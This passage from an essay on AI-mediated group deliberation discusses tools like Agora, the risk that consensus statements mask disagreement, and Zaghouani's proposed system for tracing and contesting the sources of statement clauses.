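Designers can also try to prevent vagueness directly. In the sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, the researchers told the drafting model to write very detailed statements, and set minimum lengths of ten words for the drug reviews and eight for the comments from Bowling Green. A minimum length can't do much by itself, since "We want our town to be better for everyone" is vague but passes the Bowling Green minimum with nine words. The instruction to be detailed probably does more, but it suits a slate better than a consensus statement, because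 each statement on a slate needs support from only some people.

### Teaching people to find agreement

Michiel Bakker and others built *Agora* mainly as a teaching tool. Students who could hear the recordings rated their understanding of other people's views at 5.60 out of 7, while those who could not rated theirs at 4.72. The other four survey scales showed no reliable difference.

Several students said their approach to the task changed. One first tried to get the highest score, then noticed that half of the interviewees wanted what the other half wanted, "just not as much", and started looking for an understanding between them. Another student responded to worries about skilled workers' pay by proposing a higher minimum wage for first responders.

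This answers part of the objection about conversation, because students hear real people give their reasons and have to write the compromise themselves. But the interviewees can't reply, and nobody has checked whether the skill carries over to a real meeting. The developers describe the tool as preparation for face-to-face deliberation. They admit that rewarding predicted support may work against their educational aims, and suggest giving students feedback on quality as well.

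### A text that says "we"

Bakker and colleagues describe consensus as the agreement of "a large fraction" of a group. But a statement that begins "We believe" sounds like everyone's view and doesn't show how divided the members were, which makes it easy to misuse. An official who wanted to keep the speed limits could quote the speed-limit statement as the residents' view, and a participant who had chosen "somewhat agree" in order to be reasonable would count as a supporter. The essay in Communications of the ACM warns of an "illusion of consensus". Zaghouani warns of "extracting the appearance of consent" and concludes that organisations shouldn't use these systems where participants have no real influence over the outcome.

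*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* replies that the statements are proposals, which people can criticise, revise and reject. That is a fair description when a group keeps control of its own text, but it doesn't protect members once somebody else starts quoting it.

It is easy to test whether readers are misled. Half the readers could see a statement alone, half could see it with the members' ratings, and all of them could estimate how many members agreed. If the two groups' estimates differed much, publishing the ratings would be a simple remedy. Publishing them wouldn't settle whether a government may act on a text that four out of five people endorsed, which is a question about authority that also arises for citizens' assemblies.

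### Letting participants trace and contest a statement

Zaghouani proposes a system that would show participants where each part of a statement came from. Software would split the statement into short clauses and compare each clause with every contribution. It would then remove a likely source, have the model rewrite the clause, and check how much the clause changed. Participants could ask what their contribution had influenced or why a clause was there. Each statement would also need a line naming the conflicts it left unresolved.

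Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresents them. In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. One of the 12 challenges the clause, the system offers alternative wordings, and the participant picks one. The whole group later votes on the final statement.

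This would help with some of the failures described in earlier sections. In the discussion of house prices, it should have shown that nearly the whole statement came from one person. But it has at least three problems:

- If two people make the same point, removing either contribution may leave the clause unchanged, so the test could wrongly suggest that neither mattered.
- Every clause must have at least one source, which could rule out ideas that nobody had proposed. The education campaign was such an idea, and inventing one is sometimes how a mediator finds a compromise.
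- A participants' veto needs the support of, for example, 20% of those taking part, and only forces the group to reconsider. That would be 40 people in the transport example, so the 12 couldn't use it without finding allies.

Tracing could also make people less candid, which would undo one of the advantages of private mediation. In a group of five, even an anonymous source would often be easy to guess. Zaghouani acknowledges this tension and suggests letting participants choose how much others can see.

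The proposal is a design that nobody has tested as a whole. Zaghouani estimates that a trial with about 750 people would cost between $11,000 and $15,000. The trial would compare the full system with human facilitators, with AI mediation that offers neither tracing nor a veto, and with versions that lack either the display of sources or the right to challenge. It could show whether people trust a statement more when they can see how it was made, which Zaghouani treats as an open question.
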